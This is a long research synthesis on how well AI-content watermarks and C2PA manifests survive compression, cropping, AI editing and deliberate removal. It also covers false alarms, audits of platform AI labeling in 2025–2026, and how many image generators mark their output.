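Researchers test how well a watermark lasts by marking a set of files, changing them in controlled ways and running the detector again. The survival rate they report depends on how many false alarms they allow, so results from tests with different thresholds are hard to compare. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, good watermarks survived ordinary compression. Heavy cropping and AI tools that redraw the picture are much more likely to make detection fail.

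### Compression and resizing

The best published figures are for Google's watermark, SynthID. For *SynthID-Image* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind marked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 common changes to them at 512 by 512 pixels, and checked whether the mark could still be detected. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the harshest version of each change. The detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the changes varied at random, and 99.72% at the harshest settings.

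The team put several rival watermarks through the same test. The table gives the share of marks found at the harshest settings.

| Watermark | Lower image quality | Changes to the picture's geometry | Several changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 99.99% | 99.97% | 98% |
| WAM (Meta) | 99% | 76% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 (Meta) | 99.98% | 52% | 31% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 76–77% | 50% | 7–8% |
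| StegaStamp (2020) | 100% | 15–16% | 27–28% |

Lower image quality hardly affected four of the five watermarks, but only SynthID-O withstood every test. Changes in geometry are harder to withstand because many decoders look for each part of the pattern in a particular place.

Google tested its own technology and chose which changes to test. SynthID-O is a variant for outside partners, so the version in Google's products may perform differently. The rivals' figures are useful mainly for showing how much watermarks' results can differ in the same test.

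A watermark can always be made tougher by making it more visible, so the team also collected 10,000 human ratings for each method, half of them of unmarked images. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. StegaStamp scored perfectly when image quality was lowered, but it added the most visible flaws, a trade-off that few photographers or AI companies would accept.

Finding a watermark is also easier than reading the number inside it. When the team judged SynthID-O by its 136-bit number instead of a separate detection score, the result for the harshest combinations fell from 98% to about 92%. That test allowed some wrong bits, but a soft binding needs the right number to find a manifest, so the share of manifests it could recover might be even lower.

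*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), an independent test of watermarks that anyone can download, also found that some handle compression well. SynthID was not included because it cannot be downloaded. The test applied 14 routine changes to 85 images. To be ranked, a watermark had to keep at least 95% of its bits correct after ordinary JPEG compression, even on the type of image it handled worst. Pixel Seal, the Meta watermark that Nemecek and colleagues used, offered the best balance of durability, invisibility, speed and cost.

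In testing, the same compressed file could also give different bits on different processors, because the software converted its colours slightly differently. A phone and a server could therefore read a badly damaged mark differently.

### Cropping, screenshots and uploads

In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's Content Seal, a watermark already in use. Its reporters made 40 pictures with Meta's image generator, Muse Image, and checked them with the preview version of Meta's public detector. According to the Reuters story in GDN Online, the detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

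The test used only 40 pictures, so the true failure rate for crops like these could be from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the mark should survive common edits but may be lost in heavy cropping. Cutting away half of a picture is heavy cropping, but people often do it to make a face or a caption fill the screen. EBU Spotlight, from the European Broadcasting Union, lists cropping among the most common changes to images.

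Rotation by a few degrees is another weak point. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 watermarks at a threshold of one false alarm in 10,000. Many modern ones tolerated moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, but many otherwise robust ones failed when the picture was rotated. Most of the few that survived rotation had a mechanism for working out how the picture had moved. Designers can add such a mechanism to an existing watermark, so this weakness looks fixable.

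The evidence on screenshots is thinner. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that in 2026 Google's detector still found SynthID in a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of it and shared it on several platforms. This shows that the mark can survive screenshots and sharing, but not how often it does, because a hoax whose watermark had disappeared would not have been reported as a success for watermarks. Photographing a screen or a print is harsher than taking a screenshot. StegaStamp was designed to survive being photographed, which helps explain why its mark is so visible.

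Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, submitted 400 pictures to OpenAI's checking tool: 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that had been posted on X, and 200 old photographs from Flickr. The tool found no manifests, because X removes them. It found SynthID in 36 of the AI images and in none of the photographs.

The resulting rate of 18% greatly underestimates survival, because OpenAI had only just started adding the watermark. None of the 145 images posted before April 25, 2026 had it, compared with 36 of the 55 (65%) posted from that day on. Some of the other 19 were probably made before OpenAI began marking, or while it was marking only part of its output, and some may have lost the mark. Without the original files, Ali couldn't tell which images had lost it. SynthID survived X's processing at least 36 times, while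 no manifest did.

### Audio and video

Tests of audio and video are smaller. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested watermarks on 46 audio clips with ten changes, including MP3 compression and added noise, and found that the AudioSeal watermark did best overall. They first lined up each compressed clip with the original to correct for small delays that compression adds. Someone who has only the copy can't do this, so the researchers repeated the test without the alignment.

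AudioSeal is also limited as a soft binding because its 16 bits allow only 65,536 different numbers. A busy music service would soon run out of numbers for its manifests. A random guess would also match the expected number about once in 65,000 tries, which is too often for a service that checks millions of recordings. AudioSeal is therefore more useful for showing that a recording is synthetic than for finding its history.

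Kazempourradi and colleagues tested video watermarks on only six clips, each two and a half seconds long, and treat the results as descriptive. Pixel Seal again gave the best balance. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) tested four watermarks on clips from three AI video generators and concluded that they were "not robust to a wide range of perturbations". The two results are compatible, since *VideoMarkBench* included attempts to remove or forge marks, while Kazempourradi and colleagues tested video only against ordinary compression, shrinking and cropping.

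### Editing with AI tools

When an AI tool changes a picture's background, it redraws much of the picture and may damage the watermark, even if the user isn't trying to remove it. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, measured this damage for eight watermarks, most of which a generator adds while making the picture. They used 100 captions for each watermark and made five kinds of edit, such as swapping an object or changing the style, with five editing tools. Then they damaged the edited pictures in seven further ways, one at a time, including compression and blur.

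| Watermark | Found after the edit | Found after the edit and one further change |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover the five editing tools. A single edit barely affected the watermarks, except for Tree-Ring, an early design of this kind. This is encouraging because ordinary photo software now includes AI editing, and many people will use it on pictures that already carry a mark.

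Lee and Cho used a lenient threshold, though, aiming for false alarms on 1% of unmarked pictures. That rate is ten times what Google allowed, a hundred times what Abud and colleagues allowed, and far too high for a large platform. Lee and Cho report that stricter thresholds did not change the ranking of the five watermarks they rechecked, but a stricter detector would still miss more marks.

### Deliberate removal

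Abud and colleagues also ran the broadest recent test of removal, trying 34 kinds of change on 1,000 images from each of two collections. The changes included ordinary damage, regenerating the picture with AI models, cleaning it with methods meant for other kinds of hidden interference, and techniques from research on removing watermarks. None of the watermarks tested withstood all of them.

Regeneration damaged watermarks the most. In this process, an AI model makes a new picture that resembles the old one, and the new content largely replaces the watermark. Watermarks added to finished pictures were especially vulnerable. Those built in during generation survived much better, particularly Gaussian Shading and MaXsive. An AI company that controls its own generator can choose this sturdier kind, but camera makers and people marking existing archives can't.

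SynthID-O can be added to existing photographs, so it is in the more vulnerable group. Google's 99.98% figure covers common changes, so it is not evidence that SynthID-O would survive regeneration.

Removing a mark reduces picture quality somewhat, and how much depends on the method. Regeneration often alters the picture noticeably, which may rule it out for some forgeries. By contrast, methods designed for removal disrupted the marks strongly with relatively little visible change. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded detection with less visible damage than JPEG compression or blurring causes. *Can You Trust What You See* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, likewise describes removing current systems' marks as simple and invisible to the eye, but removal was not its subject and it gives no success rate.

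The computing cost of trying to remove a mark is small. Abud and colleagues processed more than 2.8 million images in about 8,000 hours of GPU time, or roughly ten seconds per image, including marking and checking. Kazempourradi and colleagues paid about a dollar an hour for a cloud GPU, which works out to less than a third of a cent for ten seconds. Some methods are much slower than this average, but money clearly isn't the obstacle. Lack of technical knowledge may be, at least until somebody packages the method as a tool.

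An attacker can also try to overwrite a watermark with another one. Marks added to finished pictures mostly survived when a different kind of watermark was added on top, but applying the same method a second time usually erased the first mark. Designs with a secret key could survive if the second mark used a different key. This matters for watermarks whose software is public, because anyone can run the encoder again on a marked picture and might erase the first mark by accident.

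Access to the detector changes these results a great deal. *SynthID-Image* describes removal as "particularly easy" when the encoder or decoder is public. Google has opened its SynthID detector to the public but doesn't allow bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). This restriction hinders oracle attacks, but an attacker can still check a single finished forgery.

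Testers can't rely on a chatbot's answers to tell whether an image still has its watermark. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), researchers asked Gemini, Google's AI model, about face images that it had generated. It identified all of the images after they had removed both the visible logo and the SynthID watermark, but only 90% when they had removed just the logo. Gemini was evidently judging by appearance as well, and the researchers suspect that the removal process itself left traces. The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers when it repeatedly asked Gemini about one doctored picture that the White House had posted.

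Researchers were already testing watermark removal in 2024, when the WAVES benchmark tried 20 attacks on three watermarks and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference held a watermark-removal challenge. Nemecek and colleagues cite the challenge's winning entry as evidence that determined attackers can weaken these marks. Since then, designers have trained watermarks against a much wider range of ordinary damage, which has improved the results for compression. Attackers have also benefited from better image generators, which they use for regeneration. In Abud and colleagues' test, attacks based on FLUX, a recent generator, were among the most destructive. The gap between how well marks survive accidental damage and how well they survive deliberate removal has therefore probably widened.

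### False alarms and recovered manifests

Detecting marks in unmarked pictures can do more harm than missing a few marks. Before marking their 85 images, Kazempourradi and colleagues checked them with the standard detector for TrustMark, Adobe's watermark. It reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of them, depending on the version. The detector accepts any string of bits that fits its error-correcting code, and random bits sometimes do.

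They recommend checking for the specific number the file is supposed to have. That works if the checker already knows which file it is looking at, but someone with a stripped picture doesn't. A false alarm of this kind would seldom lead to the wrong manifest, though. TrustMark's number has 61 bits in the version they tested, which allows over two billion billion possibilities, so a random one would almost certainly be unassigned and the viewer would get no manifest. False alarms are more dangerous on a platform that treats the presence of any watermark as proof that the content is AI-generated.

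Some other thresholds may also be too optimistic. Abud and colleagues calculated theirs by assuming that each bit in an unmarked picture is as random as a coin toss, but *SynthID-Image* warns that the bits usually aren't, so Google sets thresholds by testing unmarked images. Even so, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five images shared by politicians that the SynthID detector had flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the detector. Ali found no false alarms in 200 photographs, but that result is compatible with a rate as high as 1.8%.

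Checking for more watermarks increases the chance of a false alarm. C2PA's list of soft-binding methods included 44 watermarks in September 2026. If a service ran a detector for each, and each detector independently raised a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked files, about 4% of unmarked files would trigger at least one false alarm.

Fingerprints are more likely to return the wrong manifest, since every search compares the picture with every entry in the database. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image fingerprints on databases of up to 98,985 pictures, using altered copies of 2,000 product photographs. They allowed one false match in ten million comparisons. The best method found 75.5% of the altered copies, but its training data was restricted to non-commercial use. The best method that a company could freely use found 65.0%.

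One false match in ten million sounds very safe, but the risk grows with the size of the database:

expected false matches per search = number of stored pictures × chance of a false match per comparison

With 100,000 stored pictures, this gives 0.01 wrong matches per search, or about one in every hundred searches. With ten million, it gives one per search. In practice, false matches are concentrated among pictures that look alike. Near-copies in the product catalogue caused most of them in this test, and a news archive with dozens of photographs of the same handshake would probably have the same problem.

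Combining the two methods helped. On a shared set of attacked image copies, either the watermark or the fingerprint succeeded for 69%. Fingerprints found more of the audio copies, while watermarks found more of the video. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured only whether the methods matched the right item. Recovery also depends on the repository, so a service facing the same attacks could recover at most 69% of the image copies.

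Watermarks can also interfere with fingerprints. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint of 62.0% of images so much that the marked copy no longer matched the original. ISCC is the only open fingerprint on C2PA's list that covers several media. Some recovery systems, such as the one in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), check the picture against a fingerprint stored in the manifest. If such a system used ISCC and computed the fingerprint before adding the watermark, it would often reject the correct manifest. Computing the fingerprint afterwards should avoid most of these errors.

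### Text

Text is much harder to mark than a picture. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, explains that a digital image contains a lot of noise that people can't see, whereas almost any change to a sentence is noticeable. A text watermark therefore relies on steering the choice of words towards certain favoured ones, and its detector checks whether those words appear more often than expected.

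Detecting a statistical watermark requires a fair amount of text. For example, a generator might favour a secret half of its vocabulary at each step, so that 60% of the words in marked text come from that half, compared with 50% in ordinary writing. A detector that flags 400-word texts with at least 231 favoured words would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 900 and catch about 83% of the marked ones. For a 100-word text, a similarly strict detector would need 66 favoured words and would catch only about 13% of marked texts. Many social media posts and product reviews are shorter than 100 words.

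Paraphrasing has a similar effect. If someone replaces half of the words in the 400-word text without regard to the secret list, the expected share of favoured words falls from 60% to 55%, and the detector catches only about 15% of such texts. A student who rewrites an AI essay to sound more natural would weaken the watermark without even knowing it exists.

The figures are invented, but published research supports the same conclusion. Young and colleagues report that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing, by hand or with a tool, and lose accuracy on short passages. Manifests offer little help, because C2PA's standard covers text only in formats that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents, and a paragraph copied into an email loses its manifest. Young and colleagues concentrate on images, audio and video for these reasons. Current methods can't satisfy a law that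 requires the same reliability for text.

### What laboratories can't reproduce

Laboratory tests usually apply one or two changes, but a popular picture may pass through five platforms and several screenshots. Multiplying the survival rates for each step may give a misleading overall rate, because the damage from each step is probably not independent. Compressing a file a second time at the same setting may do little further damage, while cropping after compression may do more than either would alone. If the damage were independent, a mark with a 98% chance of surviving each of five platforms would have about a 90% chance of surviving them all.

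Lee and Cho's repeated edits show that the result of the first edit can be misleading. After five successive AI edits, detection of Tree-Ring had fallen from 98% to 6%, while detection of five other watermarks was still at 100%. But for four of those five, the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures had been shrinking. A detector reports a mark as found until its score drops below the threshold, so a watermark can lose much of its safety margin before its detection rate falls. Platform tests would be more informative if they included the scores as well.

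A measured rate for a deployed system may also be out of date within weeks, because Google can update its decoder at any time, as it did after Full Fact's investigation. It has much less freedom to change the encoder, because pictures already in circulation keep their old marks. A weakness in an early version could last for years, even if new pictures get a better watermark. Jia and colleagues add that marks often fail when a file is handled in ways their designers didn't expect, and outsiders can't see what the designers of a secret system expected.

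Experiments also cannot show how many people will bother to remove marks. Most people who share AI pictures have no reason to, and someone planning a fraud may find it easier to use a generator that never adds any. The removal rates describe what a capable person can do to a marked file, but how often marks disappear in practice depends more on what platforms do to files from people who aren't trying to remove them.

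## Audits of what social platforms do with marked files

Journalists and researchers have tested platforms by making pictures and videos with AI tools, checking the files for marks, and posting them. They can then see whether the platform shows an AI label, keeps the manifest in the copies people save, and lets viewers open and read it.

Platforms have mostly promised labels. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read the policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content*. Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, said they look for marks attached to AI content.

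### How often a label appears

In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that its manifest recorded the use of generative AI and named OpenAI as the issuer, then posted the video with default settings on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. All eight platforms removed the manifest, and none let viewers see what it had contained. Only YouTube added a disclosure, "Altered or synthetic content", which doesn't mention AI and appears in a description that viewers have to click to open.

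A test of one clip can't establish a failure rate, and some of the eight platforms hadn't promised to use Content Credentials to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat seemed to have no connection with the standard. Google told The Washington Post that adoption would take time. Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X didn't reply.

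The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a much larger test. Over three weeks it made 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest was the best at labeling images, at 55%. TikTok labeled only videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and a lack of coordination between companies can't easily explain those failures.

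Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings. They told Indicator that labeling was a work in progress and would improve.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved since October. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images (14%).

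The most recent upload test is from September 21, 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool made both, so they had 17 files, which they posted on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube (videos only). A day later, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had a label.

The table compares the two 2026 tests. The last column counts only the September files whose manifests the researchers had confirmed with a public checking site before uploading them.

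| Platform | Labeled, March 2026 | Labeled, September 2026 | Labeled, September files with a confirmed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 11 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 11 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 5 |

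The two tests used different tools, so small differences between the columns mean little. Instagram's rise is too large to dismiss as an effect of the different tools, though six of its 14 labels were apparently visible only in the post's description.

Some results got worse. YouTube had labeled all of the OpenAI content in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September. That video came from a tool for software developers, so its manifest may have differed from those in OpenAI's consumer products. TikTok missed both OpenAI files and an image from Runway, though all three had confirmed manifests. Two months earlier, TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee and announced wider detection of AI content, as reported in The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

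These tests are close to a best case. The testers knew which generators they had used, uploaded the files without editing them, and were not trying to hide anything. The September test used one account and one prompt on a single day.

### Marks the platform doesn't read

Indicator reported that whether a post got a label in March depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. The device may matter because a phone might save a picture in a new format before the app sends it, which could remove the mark, but this is only a guess.

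IPTC compared the March results with the marks that each generator writes, which helps explain the mismatch between generators and platforms. OpenAI and Google record the AI source type inside a manifest, while Meta AI writes the same value in the ordinary IPTC field, without a manifest. LinkedIn labeled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta, so it evidently read manifests but not the IPTC field. Instagram recognized some of Meta AI's images but ignored manifests. TikTok and YouTube also failed to recognize Meta's images.

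Pinterest read both formats but still missed Google's content. OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA standard, and IPTC says Pinterest's software couldn't interpret Google's more complex statements. So a platform that reads Content Credentials can still miss all of those from one of the largest AI companies.

This makes the headline percentages less informative than they look. A platform's result in an audit is

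share labeled = sum, over all generators, of (generator's share of the uploads × share of its files that the platform labels)

LinkedIn labeled every item from two of the three generators and none from Meta AI. If each generator supplied a third of the items, its score would be (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 67%, which is what Indicator measured. Pinterest would get the same score by missing a different company's files. But if Meta AI made 60% of the AI pictures that people post on LinkedIn, the platform would label only 40% of those pictures, and if Meta AI made 10%, it would label 90%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real mix. A list of the generators whose files a platform misses is therefore more useful than the overall rate, and the platform can use it to decide what to fix.

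In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every item that OpenAI's tools had made. The whole process worked, from generation through upload to labeling, even though OpenAI owns none of these platforms. This is good evidence that nothing about uploading makes labeling impractical.

IPTC recommends that every generator write both a manifest and the ordinary IPTC field. In March, Pinterest could have recognized Google's files if they had carried the IPTC field, and LinkedIn could have recognized Meta's if they had carried a manifest. Adding a second mark takes little work, because a generator's software needs to change only once. Otherwise, each platform has to handle each generator's way of marking files.

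By September, two of the tools, Kling AI and HappyHorse, were marking their files in a third format, a metadata field called "AIGC". Their files had neither the IPTC value nor a manifest that the checking site could read. Instagram and YouTube labeled HappyHorse's video but not Kling's, although both carried the field, so the field probably did not trigger those labels. X labeled neither company's files.

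Platforms also use methods that don't depend on machine-readable marks. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 without explaining how it works. Gao and colleagues report that Pinterest says it has classifiers for AI images with no obvious markers. In the September test, files from the generator Luma had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark that the researchers could find, yet YouTube labeled Luma's video and Instagram labeled its image. Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labeled 34 of 52 uploads (65%), and some of those labels may also have come from classifiers.

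YouTube's own rules explain other gaps. As of March 2026, YouTube said it would carry forward a manifest's AI disclosure only if the manifest used version 2.1 or higher of the C2PA standard and indicated that AI had made the entire video. A real interview with one fabricated scene wouldn't qualify, although it might deceive more people than a fully synthetic clip.

Another explanation is that platforms read the marks but don't tell viewers. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months. Upload tests can't detect this, because a platform that reads the data without displaying it looks the same as one that never checks for it.

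Critics think the main problem is motivation. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, said labeling was evidently not the platforms' highest priority, and IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA and lack only the will. The results mostly support the critics. Different versions of a standard do complicate the work, but a company with thousands of engineers can test its software on files from three well-known generators, as a journalist did in a few weeks. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reasonably asked companies that disagree to name the specific technical obstacles so that others can help.

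### What is left in the saved copy

When someone saves a picture from a platform, the platform's AI label isn't saved with it, so the next platform has to rely on whatever marks remain in the saved copy. None of the eight platforms that The Washington Post tested kept the manifest.

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked this again in September 2026 by downloading their own posts. They used the normal menus to save all the files from TikTok, videos from Instagram and images from X, and got YouTube's copies from the area where creators manage their videos. Most of the original marks were gone, and the only ones left were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could detect, including the SynthID watermark. The sample is small, since four of the 17 original files had contained SynthID, but the result agrees with Ali's larger collection of images from X, where the watermark survived and the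 manifests did not.

Unusually, TikTok consistently wrote its own AI signal into the files of posts it labeled, both as ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record that the public checking site could read. Another platform can then label a video saved from TikTok without having seen the original. Some of YouTube's copies had C2PA data. The researchers found no trace of the label in most files downloaded from Instagram and X.

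TikTok can add a new mark only if it recognizes the old one. When it failed to recognize OpenAI's video, it removed the manifest without recording a label in its place. The video didn't have a SynthID watermark either, so the saved copy probably had no mark left.

A news organization can also sign a photograph properly and still publish it on its website without the signature. Many publishers deliver pictures through content delivery networks, companies that keep copies on servers around the world and resize them for different screens. At an IPTC conference, Armstrong (2025) described how this affects CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster. The networks often strip C2PA and IPTC data, especially when they resize a picture. Content Credentials also often get lost or fail verification earlier, in the system where CBC stores its pictures.

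IPTC's Metawatch project fetches images from websites, mainly those of news publishers, and checks each one for a manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images (0.22%) in the crawl of July 1, 2026 had one. Thirteen of the manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and the other contained a hash that no longer matched the picture, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes an image.

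The 0.22% figure is too high for the news industry, because four of the 15 images with manifests were on IPTC's own website. The latest signature was OpenAI's on six images, IPTC's on four, Adobe's on three and the design company Canva's on two, so none was from a camera maker. The number of such images had grown from four in May, but the crawl had also grown by about half.

The Metawatch crawl shows how rarely a reader who checks the pictures on news sites would find a manifest. Its figure can't be used as a survival rate, because most of the 6,845 pictures probably never had a manifest. Few cameras write them, and many of the pictures are older than the standard. To measure survival, IPTC would need to know how many of the pictures had one before publication.

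### What viewers can see and open

Where a label appears matters nearly as much as whether it exists. For the master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Kuipers collected 6,039 YouTube Shorts and 6,276 TikTok videos with AI-related hashtags. Of the YouTube videos, 51.9% had an AI label, but the label appeared in the player in only 25 of them. The other labels were in the expanded description, where someone swiping through short videos would almost never see them.

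YouTube has since announced improvements to its AI labels, in May 2026. When Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts that August, 82% of the AI labels they found on YouTube were directly visible, compared with 60% on Instagram and all of those on TikTok and X. In October, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube labels AI-generated music* that YouTube had also extended labeling to AI-generated songs.

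Opening the manifest is still much harder than seeing a label. On Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label or its description can indicate what kind of signal triggered it. YouTube may also name the company that signed the manifest, in a line such as "Info from OpenAI", but this leaves out the rest of the manifest, such as the edits. X's labels can't be clicked.

Viewers can use separate software to read a file's manifest, but only if the file still has one. In 2025 Digimarc released a Chrome extension that displays Content Credentials on web pages. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) called the extension mostly useless after two weeks of testing, and blamed patchy adoption of the standard rather than the extension itself.

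### Ordinary posts

Upload tests start with marked files, while many files in an ordinary feed have lost their marks or never had any. Studies of existing posts include both kinds of unmarked file, but researchers usually can't tell which is which.

In the Delft study, 36.9% of the TikTok videos had an AI label. Creators had added nearly all of these labels, and TikTok had labeled just 1.5% of the videos. The videos dated from November 2023 to early 2025, before the improvements that the upload tests found. YouTube doesn't reveal who added a label.

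Kuipers also checked 616 videos, half of them labeled, against each platform's own rules. TikTok's rules required labels on 151 of the 154 labeled videos, but also on 74 of the 154 unlabeled ones. YouTube's rules required labels on only 49 of the 154 labeled videos. Most of the rest were clearly unrealistic, so YouTube didn't require labels on them, though the labels were not false.

The thesis concludes from this sample that TikTok labeled 67% of the videos that needed it and YouTube 63%. The TikTok figure is too high, because labeled videos made up half of the sample but little more than a third of the TikTok collection. Weighting the sample to match the full collections gives about 54% for TikTok and 65% for YouTube. Every video also had an AI hashtag, so these creators were already fairly open about using AI.

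The 2026 posts better show what happens when creators are less open. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August, using 15 keywords on sensitive subjects, such as "war", "police" and "Trump", and five about AI. They examined 500 of the posts closely and judged 75 to be deepfakes under the European Commission's guidelines. Of the 43 deepfakes found with the sensitive keywords, 14 (33%) had an AI label. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

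The labeling rate for these 43 posts was about half the 61% in the same researchers' upload test. A lower rate is expected, since people who post fake war footage are more likely to have removed the marks or chosen a generator that doesn't add them. But the researchers had no original files to compare, so ordinary reposting could equally explain the missing labels. With so few posts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

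The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had classified as unclear or as showing no signs of manipulation had an AI label. If those labels were right, viewers could learn from them that AI had been used, which three experienced researchers couldn't tell from examining the posts at length.

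Platforms may worry that labels will drive viewers away, and the evidence on this is mixed. Kuipers found that TikTok videos labeled by their creators tended to have slightly more views than unlabeled ones, but this may be because popular creators are more careful about labeling. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies that found engagement can fall.

### Advertisements

Advertising differs from other content because the platform is paid to show it and often supplies the AI tool. Since July 2026 Google has offered a panel called "How this ad was made". Hutchinson (2026), in *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads*, explains that Google adds the disclosure automatically to ads made with its own AI tools and uses SynthID and C2PA data to detect other AI-made ads. Advertisers can also declare their use of AI. Viewers normally have to open the ad's three-dot menu to see the panel, though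 Google puts a label on the ad itself where local rules require one. Meta has also updated its "AI info" labels for ads, according to Satish M (2026) in *AI Labels Everywhere*.

Disclosure of AI use in Meta's ads seems to be very rare. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and classified 3,379 files, one in 11, as containing AI media. Only two of those files disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Resemble's business depends on people believing that undisclosed AI is common, and its classifier makes mistakes. But even if it was wrong about half of the flagged files, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%.

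The study doesn't establish that Meta ignored any marks, because nobody outside the brands knows whether the files had marks when they reached Meta. Design software may have removed them first. Advertisers could still have declared the AI use themselves, but almost none did.

### Labels based on guesses

Platforms are turning to automatic detection as they find that many AI files arrive without readable marks. X had no automatic AI labels of its own in early 2026 but had them by August, and it hasn't said how it detects AI content. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a more detailed version that X presented in November. The new labels would show how a post used AI and why X's system flagged it. X says automatic tagging is much faster, and it hopes to train the system on feedback from creators who dispute a label.

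Classifiers can label content that marks can't, such as a screenshot or the output of a generator that adds no marks. But they can also label a real photograph as AI, so creators need a way to object. In 2025 Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal process for mislabeled human-made work.

YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal detection system added, but not one based on more reliable signals. This is fair to a photographer whose real footage looks synthetic, but it also lets someone who strips the manifest from a fake video remove the label that the detection system then adds.

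## Which AI generators mark their output, and who can read the marks

Some AI images get no label on social platforms because they never had a mark. Whether a generator adds a mark depends on the company and often on how the user reaches the model. A company may mark images made in its own app but not those its model makes for another firm's app.

### How many image generators add a mark

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. Ten came from companies that run their own models, such as OpenAI and Google, 30 from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The researchers made at least two images with each tool, usually one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched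 the files' metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could get, and read each tool's documentation.

They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 tools (38%), although five of these marked only some of their images.

| Kind of tool | Tools that added a mark |
|---|---|
| Companies using their own model | 8 of 10 |
| Apps that say which outside model they use | 6 of 15 |
| Apps that don't say which model they use | 3 of 15 |
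| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |

Twelve of the 19 tools added metadata or a manifest to the file, and an ordinary upload could remove either. Only eight used a watermark, including Gemini, which did both. More tools may use watermarks, because the researchers could test only for those that have a public detector.

The 38% is also a share of tools, not of images. ChatGPT and Gemini both added marks and probably make far more images than most of the phone apps in the sample, so the share of AI images that were marked when generated was probably well above 38%.

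Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies mark more often because many of them also run a search engine or social platform. These companies have their own reasons to recognize AI images, such as keeping them out of the training data for new models. A small app gains little from marking, and some customers dislike visible marks enough to pay to avoid them. Nine of the 50 tools visibly watermark their images, and five of those let users remove the watermark by ticking a box or buying a subscription.

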